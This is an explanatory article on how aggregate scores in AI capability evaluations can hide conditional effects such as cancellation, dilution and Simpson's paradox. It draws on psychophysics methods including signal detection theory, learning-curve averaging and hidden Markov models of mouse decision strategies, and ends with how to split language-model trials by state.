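# Detecting conditional effects hidden by aggregate scores in AI capability evaluations

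## What does an aggregate score average over, and what can it hide?

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as solve mathematics problems, repair software or answer physics exam questions. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions, marks the answers and usually reports only the percentage that are correct. This score is an average over many attempts, so it can stay flat while performance rises on one part of the test and falls on another. It can also dip by a point or two while performance collapses on a small part of the test. Epidemiologists and experimental psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed, and they developed many of the tools for dealing with it.

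In *Prompting Science Report 1*, for example, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to be polite to a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The model answered every question 100 times under each prompt. Its answers varied between repetitions, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

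Each of the 198 questions is an *item*, and one attempt by the model at one item is a *trial*. The model attempts each item 100 times under each prompt, which gives 19,800 trials per prompt. The two prompts are the *conditions*, which the evaluator assigns and compares. The *aggregate score* of a condition is the average result over all its trials. An item's *pass probability* under a prompt is the chance that the model solves it on a fresh trial, which the 100 repetitions estimate. The *context* is everything the model receives besides the item, including earlier conversation turns and irrelevant text. A *model state* is a property of the model that varies from trial to trial, such as its uncertainty about the answer or its belief that it is being tested.

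An aggregate score averages over items, contexts and states all at once. To see what the average hides, an evaluator divides the trials by item, context or state and compares the two prompts within each subset. The difference between the prompts within a subset is a *conditional effect*. If the conditional effects differ between subsets, there is an *interaction*.

### The overall effect as a weighted sum

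Suppose that each subset makes up the same share of the trials under both prompts. Write w for a subset's share and d for its conditional effect, the success rate under one prompt minus the success rate under the other. Then

overall effect = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

The score under each prompt is the sum of each subset's success rate times its share. The shares are the same under both prompts, so subtracting one score from the other gives the sum of each subset's difference in success rates times its share. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) gives this proof for medical treatments. In a numerical example from *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022), an effect of 0.2 in 70% of the participants and 0.6 in the other 30% gives an overall effect of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

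*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) points out that people tend to expect the aggregate effect to be the average of the subset effects, weighted by subset size, whatever the measure of effect. This holds for differences in percentage points but fails for some other common measures. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a new prompt raises the success rate from 80% to 88% on the easy items, a factor of 1.1, and from 10% to 20% on the hard ones, a factor of 2. The aggregate score rises from 45% to 54%, a factor of 1.2 rather than the midpoint, 1.55. Ratios must instead be weighted by each subset's share of the *successes* under the old prompt, and the easy items supply eight ninths of those. For odds ratios, no weights work in general. Huitfeldt and colleagues construct a trial in which the odds ratio is 3 among men, 3 among women and about 2.8 in everyone together,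 even though the treated and untreated groups are balanced. An evaluator who plans to split a score is best off using percentage points.

### Cancellation and dilution

Suppose the commanding prompt raises the success rate by 12 points on 20% of the trials and lowers it by 3 points on the other 80%. The overall effect is 0.20 × 12 − 0.80 × 3 = 0. With 19,800 trials per prompt, the prompt gains about 475 correct answers in the first group and loses about 475 in the second, so the aggregate score is the same as if the prompt had done nothing. Infinitely many combinations of shares and conditional effects produce a zero average.

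Meincke and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two prompts for GPT-4o, although scores on individual items differed by more than 60 points in either direction. Similar totals can also hide differences between models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, out of 1,348, whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers in 5,761. Its method estimates how much better a model does on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes". Removing that effect from the scores moved the two models hundreds of ranks in opposite directions.

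Dilution can hide an effect even when no opposite effect cancels it. If scores fall by 40 points on 5% of the trials and stay the same on the rest, the average falls by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which many readers would take for noise. A subset that makes up 5% of the trials cannot move the average by more than 5 points, even if the model goes from always succeeding there to always failing.

A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 shows how little an average can change when a bug affects a small share of requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three overlapping bugs initially affected about 0.8% of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4. If all of those requests had gone from success to failure, a score averaged over all traffic would have dropped by 0.8 points. The share grew after the company changed how it distributed traffic, and reached 16% in the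 worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Some users had problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. The company's own evaluations missed the degradation. In a passage quoted in Willison's weblog note *Anthropic*, the company attributes this partly to the model often recovering from isolated mistakes. The small share is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the conditional effect may also have been smaller on test items than in users' work.

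### Reversal through composition

In cancellation and dilution the average at least remains a true average of the conditional effects. Once the shares differ between the things compared, even that fails. Take two models with 100 trials each:

| | Easy trials | Hard trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

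Model B scores 5 points higher than model A on easy trials and 10 points higher on hard ones, but 33 points lower overall, because most of B's trials were hard and most of A's were easy. With the same success rates on easy and hard trials but A's mix of the two, B would score 89.5% against A's 84%. The 33-point deficit combines a 5.5-point gain from B's better performance with a 38.5-point loss from its harder mix.

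Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, though Pearson and Yule had described it half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives Simpson's figures. In a group of 52 patients, half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered, so the treatment looked useless. Yet treated men did better than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women did better than untreated women (44% against 40%). Women recovered less often than men, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated. A reversal requires subset membership to be linked to both the condition and success. If either link is missing, a treatment that helps in every subset also helps overall.

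This explains why splitting an ordinary benchmark by item cannot reverse a comparison between models. If every model takes the same items with equal weight, and 40% of the items are hard, then hard items make up 40% of every model's trials, so a model that is better in every subset is better overall. This guarantee no longer holds when trials are missing. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems could shift a score by as much as 4.6 points.

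When results are split by model state, a model that does better in every state can still do worse overall, even if both models see the same items. Suppose A and B each attempt the same 100 items once, and the columns of the table are relabeled "confident" and "unsure". The design doesn't control how often each model is confident. If A is confident on 90 items and B on 20, B can do better than A both when confident and when unsure, yet solve 33 fewer items in total. Here the aggregate comparison is fair, but the comparison within states is unreliable because the items in A's 90 confident trials and B's 20 may differ in difficulty. The same problem arises when comparing two prompts on one model if one prompt makes the model confident more often.

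The length of a model's reasoning is one such state. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models reason longer on harder questions, but that among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones are more often correct. Hard questions are therefore overrepresented in trials with long reasoning, and anyone who simply compares long trials with short ones will attribute some of the effect of difficulty to length.

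A second split that seems to refine the first can also change the mix of tasks being compared. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tracked errors at different points in a model's written reasoning. Early errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases and late ones in 22.5%. Among cases with three or four steps still to go, however, late errors had the highest rate of all, 30.6%. The paper attributes this mainly to the mix of tasks. Among these late errors, the rate was 38.1% for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 4.8% for GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The samples were too small to hold position, remaining steps and task constant together.

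Some papers use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model against one kind of bias worsens others. It found no such effect when it ignored context, but significant degradations in ambiguous contexts when it split the results by context, and calls this Simpson's paradox. If the test questions were the same before and after training, each context had the same share in both scores, and "cancellation" or "dilution" is the more exact term. The distinction matters because unequal composition requires comparing both sides on the same mix of questions, whereas cancellation requires reporting the results for each part.

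### Error bars

An aggregate score is also an estimate. The model might have answered differently on another run, and the test might have contained different items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. The total variance is the sum of their variances. The *standard error* measures the typical distance between the observed average and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a large unseen population of similar items. For right-or-wrong answers with one trial per item, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average and n is the number of items. With 198 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points.

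A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured average, here from 43% to 57%. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 items those differences were not statistically significant.

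Repeating each item 100 times averages away the prediction noise but leaves the data noise unchanged. The resulting 19,800 answers are not independent observations, and treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error at 50% to 0.36 points. For two prompts on the same items, Miller recommends computing the standard error from the per-item differences, which removes the effect of the items' general difficulty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, observes that the literature has largely reported scores without error bars.

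Even a careful error bar on an average score does not show how performance varied from item to item. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error depends only on the share correct and the number of items. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each item, while another always solves half the items and never solves the rest. On a single run, both score about 50%, with the same standard error of 3.6 points. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a milder case in which a group of real models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' performance on the table problems was more consistent when a question was repeated, but varied more between questions, than their performance on the arguments.

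The same holds for the difference between two prompts. A narrow interval around zero is good evidence that the *average* effect is small, but it is compatible with a gain of 12 points on a fifth of the trials and a loss of 3 on the rest. If the evaluator computes the interval from item-by-item differences, large opposing effects widen it because those differences vary more. Prediction noise also widens it, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart from the width alone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite, neutral and rude prompts, and most of its 95% intervals included zero. None of the differences was significant for Google's Gemini, and the paper infers that the model's accuracy is comparatively stable under changes of tone. That is a fair reading of its average accuracy on each task, but its accuracy on individual items may still have changed.

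An evaluator also can't rely on the usual error bars for each subset. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the standard method usually makes error bars too small on small specialised benchmarks, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. A subset containing 5% of GPQA Diamond has about ten items.

### When the average is the right number

Someone who must choose one prompt for all users needs the average effect, provided that the test has the same mix of items as the users' requests and all errors are about equally serious. The average is then the expected change in accuracy. A prompt that gains 12 points on a fifth of the requests and loses 3 on the rest has an average effect of zero. If that fifth can be identified in advance, using the new prompt only on those requests raises the overall score by 2.4 points.

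A report also needs to state which items its average score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The second has a wider interval, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population. Usually the wider population matters. Wang gives exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems, where the particular items matter and only prediction noise counts.

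*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale across many benchmarks, using average scores because item-level results are missing for many of the benchmarks. This makes the weights somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its influence on the scale.

The weights inside a single benchmark are also a choice. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models perform across the subject areas of 19 benchmarks, then removed items from areas that had too many. Scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven and stayed comparatively stable on those where it was even, for which the average was already a better summary. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found pairs of models whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other but whose strengths were in different categories.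 A buyer whose work falls mostly in one category is better served by the score for that category than by the overall score.

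## How have psychophysics and experimental psychology looked behind the average?

Psychophysics studies how reliably people and animals detect physical stimuli, such as a faint tone, or tell them apart, such as two patterns on a screen. Its experiments resemble benchmarks in that a participant completes hundreds or thousands of trials, and the simplest summary is an average. Psychologists began to object in the 1930s, and with more precision in the 1950s, that such an average can describe behaviour that no participant showed. The methods they developed in response divide trials by the participant's confidence, speed or attention.

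### Averaged learning curves

Suppose ten people have to work out a rule for sorting pictures into two categories. Each person guesses, getting 50% right, until they find the rule, and then makes no mistakes. One person finds the rule in block 1 of the trials, another in block 2, and so on up to block 10. The group average is 55% in block 1 and rises by 5 points per block to 100%. In block 5 it is 75%, although nobody ever has a 75% chance of being right.

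The shape of the average curve depends on when learners find the rule. Suppose learners score 50% while guessing and 100% once they find the rule, and everyone still guessing has a 20% chance of finding it in each block. The expected average after n blocks is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 60% after one block, 68% after two and 84% after five. A group of gradual learners who all start at 50% and close a fifth of their remaining gap to 100% in every block has exactly the same curve. More data on the average would never distinguish the two groups, but the spread of individual scores does so immediately. When the average is 75%, the sudden learners are all at 50% or 100% and the gradual ones are all at 75%.

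Murray Sidman showed in *A Note on Functional Relations Obtained from Group Data* (1952) that smooth individual curves can also mislead when averaged. Suppose one learner closes 50% of the remaining gap in every block and another closes 5%. Their average closes 27.5% of its gap in the first block but only about 5% in the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to learn. The average appears to slow down even though each learner closes a constant share of the remaining gap. Sidman concluded from such cases, according to *Sidman or statistics?* (2021), that statistical inferences from group studies give no information about the behaviour of individual subjects.

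In *The Backward Curve* (1953), Hayes proposed a way to average learning curves without hiding sudden jumps. The researcher sets a criterion for having learned the task, labels the block in which each participant reaches it as block 0, and then averages backwards over blocks −1, −2 and so on. This lines up jumps that happened at different times. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners whose accuracy each jumped from about 50% to near 100% at a random point. The ordinary average rose gently over the whole experiment, while the backward curve rose almost vertically. In two experiments with people, who sorted striped patterns or speckled rectangles by a simple rule, accuracy rose by about 40 points between one block of six trials and the next.

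Aligning the curves on a criterion can also create a jump. Suppose a learner has a constant 75% chance of being right and the criterion is a single block with at least five of six correct. Blocks before the criterion must then have four or fewer correct and average 59%, while the criterion block has five or six and averages 89%. The backward curve jumps by 30 points even though the learner has not improved. Research on unconscious perception has a related problem when it selects the trials on which people report seeing nothing. Smith and Ell tested their own result for this artefact by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the criterion, each 10,000 times. They also required learners to hold the criterion level for 20 blocks. People in the experiments scored about 55% before the criterion and 96% after it. The simulation showed almost no distortion at those levels,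 because a learner near 50% seldom gets five of six right by luck and the criterion therefore excludes few blocks from the pre-criterion average.

Estes replied to the critics of averaging in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956). He accepted that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average, so nobody can infer the shape of the individual curves from the group curve alone. But a theory of individual learning implies a particular group curve, and group data can refute that prediction. Averaging also preserves some shapes. The average of several straight lines is a straight line whose slope is the average of their slopes, but the average of exponential curves with different rates, such as those of the two learners above, is not an exponential curve.

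Half a century later, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, examined individual records from conditioning and maze experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. Most animals switched abruptly from untrained to trained levels of responding, and the gradual curve came from averaging over animals. Harris later fitted the same kind of function to individual rats' data, but found that responding often started late and then increased relatively gradually. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 people's curves on four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements each. Several smooth pieces joined together described the curves better than a single piece did, and performance typically dipped briefly at a join before rising above its earlier level. The average was a poor guide to individual learning in all three studies,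 although not all individuals learned in one step.

Averaging within a single animal can also hide changes. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, point out that one score per training session hides any jump within the session. They also describe an experiment in which mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. The researchers mixed in occasional trials without water. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on those trials than on the rewarded ones, perhaps because thirst or exploration interfered when water was available. A score based only on rewarded trials would have made the learning appear to happen much later.

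Machine learning has a close parallel, because the result of training a model depends partly on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models, differing only in their seed, on synthetic tasks that require generalising to longer inputs. Performance was often bimodal, with some seeds succeeding, others failing and few in between. If 30% of the seeds reach 95% and the rest reach 5%, the mean is 32%, a score that hardly any trained model would get. The share of successful seeds changed smoothly as the models grew, but performance with a single seed could improve suddenly from one size to the next.

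### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory grew out of experiments in which an observer reports whether a faint signal was present. The theory assumes that every trial supplies some amount of evidence, which varies at random but is higher on average when there is a signal. The observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Two rates summarise the answers. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the other trials that do. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread on both kinds of trial, then

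sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(95%) = 1.64. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages of the evidence. A negative c means a bias towards "yes".

Three graders who check mathematical solutions, half of them sound and half flawed, can have the same accuracy for different reasons:

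| | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Grader B | 95% | 35% | 80% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| Grader C | 65% | 5% | 80% | 2.03 | +0.63 |

Graders B and C distinguish sound from flawed solutions better than A does, but B accepts too readily and C rejects too readily. With a neutral criterion, either would score 84.5%. Their equal scores also depend on half the solutions being sound. If 80% were sound, B would score 89% and C 71%.

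Suppose a single grader behaves like B in the table on half of the trials and like C on the other half. The pooled hit rate is (95% + 65%)/2 = 80% and the pooled false-alarm rate is (35% + 5%)/2 = 20%, the same as A's. A grader who alternates between opposite biases therefore looks unbiased, and less sensitive than they are in either half. Measuring sensitivity and bias separately does not reveal this unless the researcher also separates the two sets of trials.

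If observers also rate their confidence, each confidence level can serve as a separate criterion. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random signal trial produces stronger evidence of a signal than a random trial without one. It is 0.5 for an observer who can't tell the two kinds of trial apart and 1 for one who always can, and it doesn't assume that the evidence is normally distributed.

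### Errors on easy trials

A psychometric function relates the strength of a stimulus to the chance of a particular response. For a mouse that has to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or right, the function is usually an S-shaped curve, and its steepness measures how well the animal uses the stimulus. But observers also make mistakes on stimuli that they can obviously perceive. In rodent experiments such lapses can take up 10–20% of all trials, according to Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. The standard model adds two lapse parameters, γR and γL:

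P(right) = γR + (1 − γR − γL) × 1/(1 + e^−(b + wx))

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, positive on the right and negative on the left, w is the weight the animal gives it, and b is a bias to one side. If γR and γL are both 0.1, the curve runs from 10% to 90% instead of 0% to 100%. This is equivalent to a mixture in which the animal uses the stimulus on 80% of trials and picks a side at random on the other 20%. Without the lapse parameters, the fit can account for errors on easy stimuli only by making the whole curve shallower, so an inattentive animal would look like one with poor eyesight.

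Averaging over participants also flattens the curve of error rate against difficulty. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* plots five people whose error rates rise equally steeply with difficulty but from different starting points. The average curve is less steep than any of the five.

### Fast and slow responses

Psychology experiments record a response time on almost every trial, and a *conditional accuracy function* uses these times to split the accuracy score. The researcher sorts each condition's trials from fastest to slowest, divides them into equal groups, often five, and computes the accuracy of each group. A common application is the flanker task, in which people identify a symbol in the middle of a row while ignoring its neighbours. Suppose accuracy is 97% at every speed when the neighbours match the target, but 60%, 88%, 95%, 96% and 96% from the fastest fifth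 to the slowest when they conflict with it. Average accuracy under conflict is 87%, which is 10 points lower, but the gap is 37 points among the fastest responses and 1 point among the slowest. Gratton, Coles and colleagues (1988) found that very fast responses to conflicting displays were wrong more often than right. The neighbours evidently drive the response before the target does, which average accuracy doesn't show.

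*Delta plots* do something similar for the response times themselves. For each condition the researcher finds, say, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile of the response times, and then subtracts one condition from the other at each percentile:

Δ(q) = Q_conflict(q) − Q_match(q)

From the fastest responses to the slowest, conflict might slow people by 40, 25 and 0 milliseconds in one task and by 5, 20 and 40 in another. Both average about 22 milliseconds, but the effect shrinks with slower responses in the first task and grows in the second. It usually grows in flanker tasks and often shrinks in the Simon task, where people press a left or right key according to a stimulus's colour and its position is irrelevant. De Jong, Liang and Lauber (1994) used the shrinking effect to argue that position triggers a response automatically and that its influence then dies away. Other researchers attribute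 the shrinking to active suppression, and the plot alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Response time is a *post-treatment variable*, because researchers measure it after applying the condition, which may have changed it. Conflict slows people down, so their attention may differ between the fastest fifth of conflict trials and the fastest fifth of matching trials. A difference between percentiles compares two distributions, so it need not equal the delay conflict causes on any particular trial.

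### After an error

People often respond more slowly just after a mistake, which many psychologists take as a sign of added caution. The traditional measure of this *post-error slowing* is the mean response time after errors minus the mean response time after correct answers. Dutilh, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2012), in *How to Measure Post-Error Slowing*, showed that gradual drifts in performance distort this measure.

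Suppose a participant is alert for 200 trials, responding in 500 milliseconds with 5% errors, and then tired for 200 trials, responding in 700 milliseconds with 20% errors. Suppose also that errors have no effect on the next response. Of the 50 trials that follow an error, 40 fall in the tired half, so the mean response time after an error is 660 milliseconds. The mean for the 350 trials that follow a correct answer is 591 milliseconds. The traditional measure would show 69 milliseconds of slowing after errors, even though the errors caused none. If the participant instead became careless in the second half, responding in 400 milliseconds with 20% errors, the same calculation would show a speed-up of 34 milliseconds.

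Dutilh and colleagues instead subtract the response time on the trial before each error from the response time on the trial after it, and average these differences. These two trials nearly always come from the same stretch of the session, so the drift cancels and the example gives a difference of about zero. The correction assumes that the trial before an error is a fair baseline. If people speed up just before an error, some of the apparent slowing is a return to their normal pace.

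### Mice that switch strategies

Ashwood and colleagues studied the slow changes in performance that Dutilh and colleagues had corrected for as a nuisance. They reanalysed the choices of 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. The lapse model assumes that a mouse's attention fails independently on each trial, with the same probability every time. The alternative is that inattention comes in long stretches. Both accounts can produce identical psychometric functions, so telling them apart requires knowing the order of the trials.

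The researchers used a *hidden Markov model*. It assumes that the animal is in one of a small number of states on each trial, which nobody observes directly, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Each state has its own strategy, written as

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(w · x))

where x now contains the stimulus, a constant for side bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus, and w contains the weight of each in that state. The lapse model is the special case with two states, one of which ignores the stimulus, and the same chance of a lapse on every trial.

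An algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current estimates of the strategies and switching rates to compute how probable each state is on each trial. It passes through the session once forwards and once backwards, so that both earlier and later choices count. For instance, a run of leftward choices despite clear stimuli on the right makes a left-biased state very probable for the whole run. The second step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the strategies and switching rates. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

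Adding states always allows a closer fit to the training data, so Ashwood and colleagues compared the models on held-out trials. For one example mouse, the three-state model made the average held-out choice about 6% more probable than the lapse model did (0.09 bits per trial). Over 900 trials, that makes the full sequence of choices 2.4 × 10²⁴ times more probable. The three-state model did better than the lapse model for all 37 mice, though it predicted choices only 2.8% more accurately on average. Models with four or five states did slightly better still, but the researchers chose three states partly because they were easy to interpret.

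In one of those states, which accounted for 69% of its trials, the example mouse relied on the stimulus and was correct 90% of the time. In the other two, it strongly favored the left (15% of trials, 60% correct) or the right (16% of trials, 58% correct). Its overall accuracy was therefore 80%. Across the mice, the engaged state typically lasted 24 trials and the biased states 12 or 13, whereas a lapse model with a 20% lapse rate predicts runs of lapses averaging 1.25 trials. Most 90-trial sessions contained at least one switch, so the states did not just reflect differences between days.

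Ashwood and colleagues tested whether attention might instead drift gradually, with the model only cutting the drift into pieces. They fitted a rival model in which the weights change a little on every trial, and it predicted held-out choices less well for all 37 mice. When they simulated gradual drift, the two models did about equally well, so the method doesn't automatically favour discrete states. A model with two or three states also outperformed the lapse model for 24 of 27 people who judged moving dots. In the two-state model, these people switched between opposite biases, like the grader who alternates between B and C, rather than between attention and inattention.

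A difference in accuracy between the states is weak evidence on its own, because the algorithm inferred the states from the same choices that determine accuracy. Measurements that the model never used are more convincing. For example, response times differed between the engaged and biased states in every mouse, and the most extreme times occurred in the biased states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* relates such states to bodily signs in mice that ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. A weaker safeguard is to vary how the states are defined. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* used a hidden Markov model to discard periods of poor performance, then repeated key analyses with two other definitions of attentiveness.

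### What carries over to language models

An evaluator can save a conversation with a language model at any point and sample a hundred continuations from the identical context, whereas an experimenter cannot return a mouse to trial 40 of a session and let it choose again. The evaluator can also change a single sentence in the context, such as an earlier answer by the model, to see what difference it makes. Because the model doesn't remember earlier attempts, the evaluator can repeat each item and estimate its pass probability directly. Psychologists usually have to pool over similar stimuli, because a person who has answered a question once will remember it.

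This independence also limits what the time-based methods can find. If every item starts in a fresh context, no state carries over from one item to the next, so runs of failures must come from the order of the items or from changes in the system that serves the model, such as the faults at Anthropic in August 2025. Post-error analysis and hidden Markov models are more useful within a long conversation or task, where earlier text stays in the context.

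Response time is the hardest measure to apply to AI models, because the seconds a model takes depend largely on hardware and server load. For models that reason in text, the number of tokens (word fragments) they write is a better proxy. *Don't Overthink it* in effect computed a conditional accuracy function when it found that shorter attempts at a given question were more often correct.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied answers given without written reasoning, using a model's layers in place of time. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and the researchers converted the output of every layer into a provisional answer. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of a chosen wrong one through the final layer. They applied this measure to 18 language models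 with up to 405 billion parameters and found that decisions generally came later on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. On such questions, the wrong city was ahead in the middle layers of one mid-sized model, and the right one was ahead at the end. Adding measures from across the layers also improved predictions of human response times and other signs of difficulty, compared with using the final output alone.

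However, layer depth distinguishes between items better than between trials of the same item. The same context produces the same layer outputs each time, apart from small numerical differences, so layer depth cannot explain why two attempts at one item end differently until their texts diverge.

### A signal-detection study of three models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied signal detection theory to two small instruction-tuned models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and to a version of Llama without instruction tuning. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions once at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Sensitivity therefore measures whether a model gives higher probabilities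 to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, not how many questions it answers correctly.

In human experiments, paying people more for hits shifts their criterion and leaves their sensitivity unchanged. Cacioli registered the prediction that temperature would act the same way. Temperature did shift the criterion, but the AUC also rose with temperature for all three models on both question sets, by 0.07 to 0.15, far more than the 0.016 the study had set as negligible. Accuracy fell as the AUC rose. For the untuned Llama on one set of questions, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy dropped from 59% to 34%.

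The model's ability to judge its own knowledge had not improved. Changing a person's criterion does not change the stimulus, but changing the temperature changes which answer the model writes, and therefore which trials count as signal and which as noise. At high temperatures, the additional wrong answers probably include many to which the model assigns low probability, and these are easy to tell from the correct ones. On this reading, the higher AUC comes largely from a change in the mix of trials.

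The study's claim that signal detection reveals differences invisible to ordinary calibration scores has weaker support. Calibration scores measure how far a model's stated or implied confidence departs from its accuracy. Cacioli planned to compare models with nearly equal calibration errors, but the errors were too far apart. From a fallback comparison, he concludes that Mistral is more sensitive than the tuned Llama, with values of 1.97 and 1.39 on d_a, a version of d′ for unequal spreads. But Mistral's estimate falls to around 1.5 when the confidence bins hold equal numbers of trials, and Llama has the higher AUC, at 0.77 against Mistral's 0.71. Cacioli also suggests that instruction tuning mainly shifts Llama's criterion, because d_a hardly differs between the two versions. However, their AUCs differ by 0.06, which again exceeds the study's own threshold.

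The evidence also varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, judging by the slopes of the transformed ROC curves in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Direct fits of the two spreads support this less consistently. Whichever spread is taken as the numerator, the reported ratios contradict the slopes for at least one model.

Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. In a manual check, the automatic scoring missed 30% of the correct answers, often because the reply was long-winded or used an alias that wasn't listed. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally, but temperature changes the replies, so the assumption needs testing. The log-probabilities also reflect how natural an answer sounds. In most cases the models gave their own wrong answers about as high a probability as the reference answers, though they separated the reference answers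 well from randomly chosen wrong ones.

Each model answered each question only once per temperature, so a high AUC may mean that the model is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones, or that, across attempts at the same question, it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Asking each question many times at a fixed temperature and computing the AUC within each question would separate these two effects.

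## What counts as a language model's state, and how can it be measured?

While a language model works on an item, it computes thousands of numbers for every token. Any of these numbers, or anything in the text it writes, could describe its state, so an evaluator who wants to split trials by state has to choose a variable and a way to measure it. The conclusions the split can support depend largely on when the variable takes its value, because a condition can only affect what comes after it.

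### When the variable takes its value

| Splitting variable | Example | What a split by it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Context that the evaluator assigns | Irrelevant text before the question | Whether the context changes the effect of the condition |
| State before the condition | Confidence in a first answer, before a hint | The effect of the condition on trials that start in that state |
| State during the answer | Doubt in the written reasoning | Which states accompany success under each condition |
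| Property of the outcome | Whether the model answered or abstained | Which kinds of result each condition produces |

Suppose an evaluator gives a hint on a random half of the trials to see whether it helps. If the evaluator also adds irrelevant text at random, the trials with and without the text are comparable, so any difference in the hint's effect between them, beyond chance, must come from the text. The hint can't influence the model's confidence in a first answer given before it, so comparing hinted with unhinted trials among the unsure ones gives a fair estimate of the hint's effect on those trials. But the evaluator didn't assign confidence at random, and unsure trials come mostly from hard items, so a larger effect among them may be due to difficulty rather than low confidence. Doubt in the written reasoning is a post-treatment variable, like response time in the flanker task, because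 the hint may change which trials contain it.

Splitting results by outcome can mislead. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with a fifth option, to abstain. Accuracy among the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. But the model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of the total. The higher accuracy reflects which questions dropped out and is not evidence that any answer improved.

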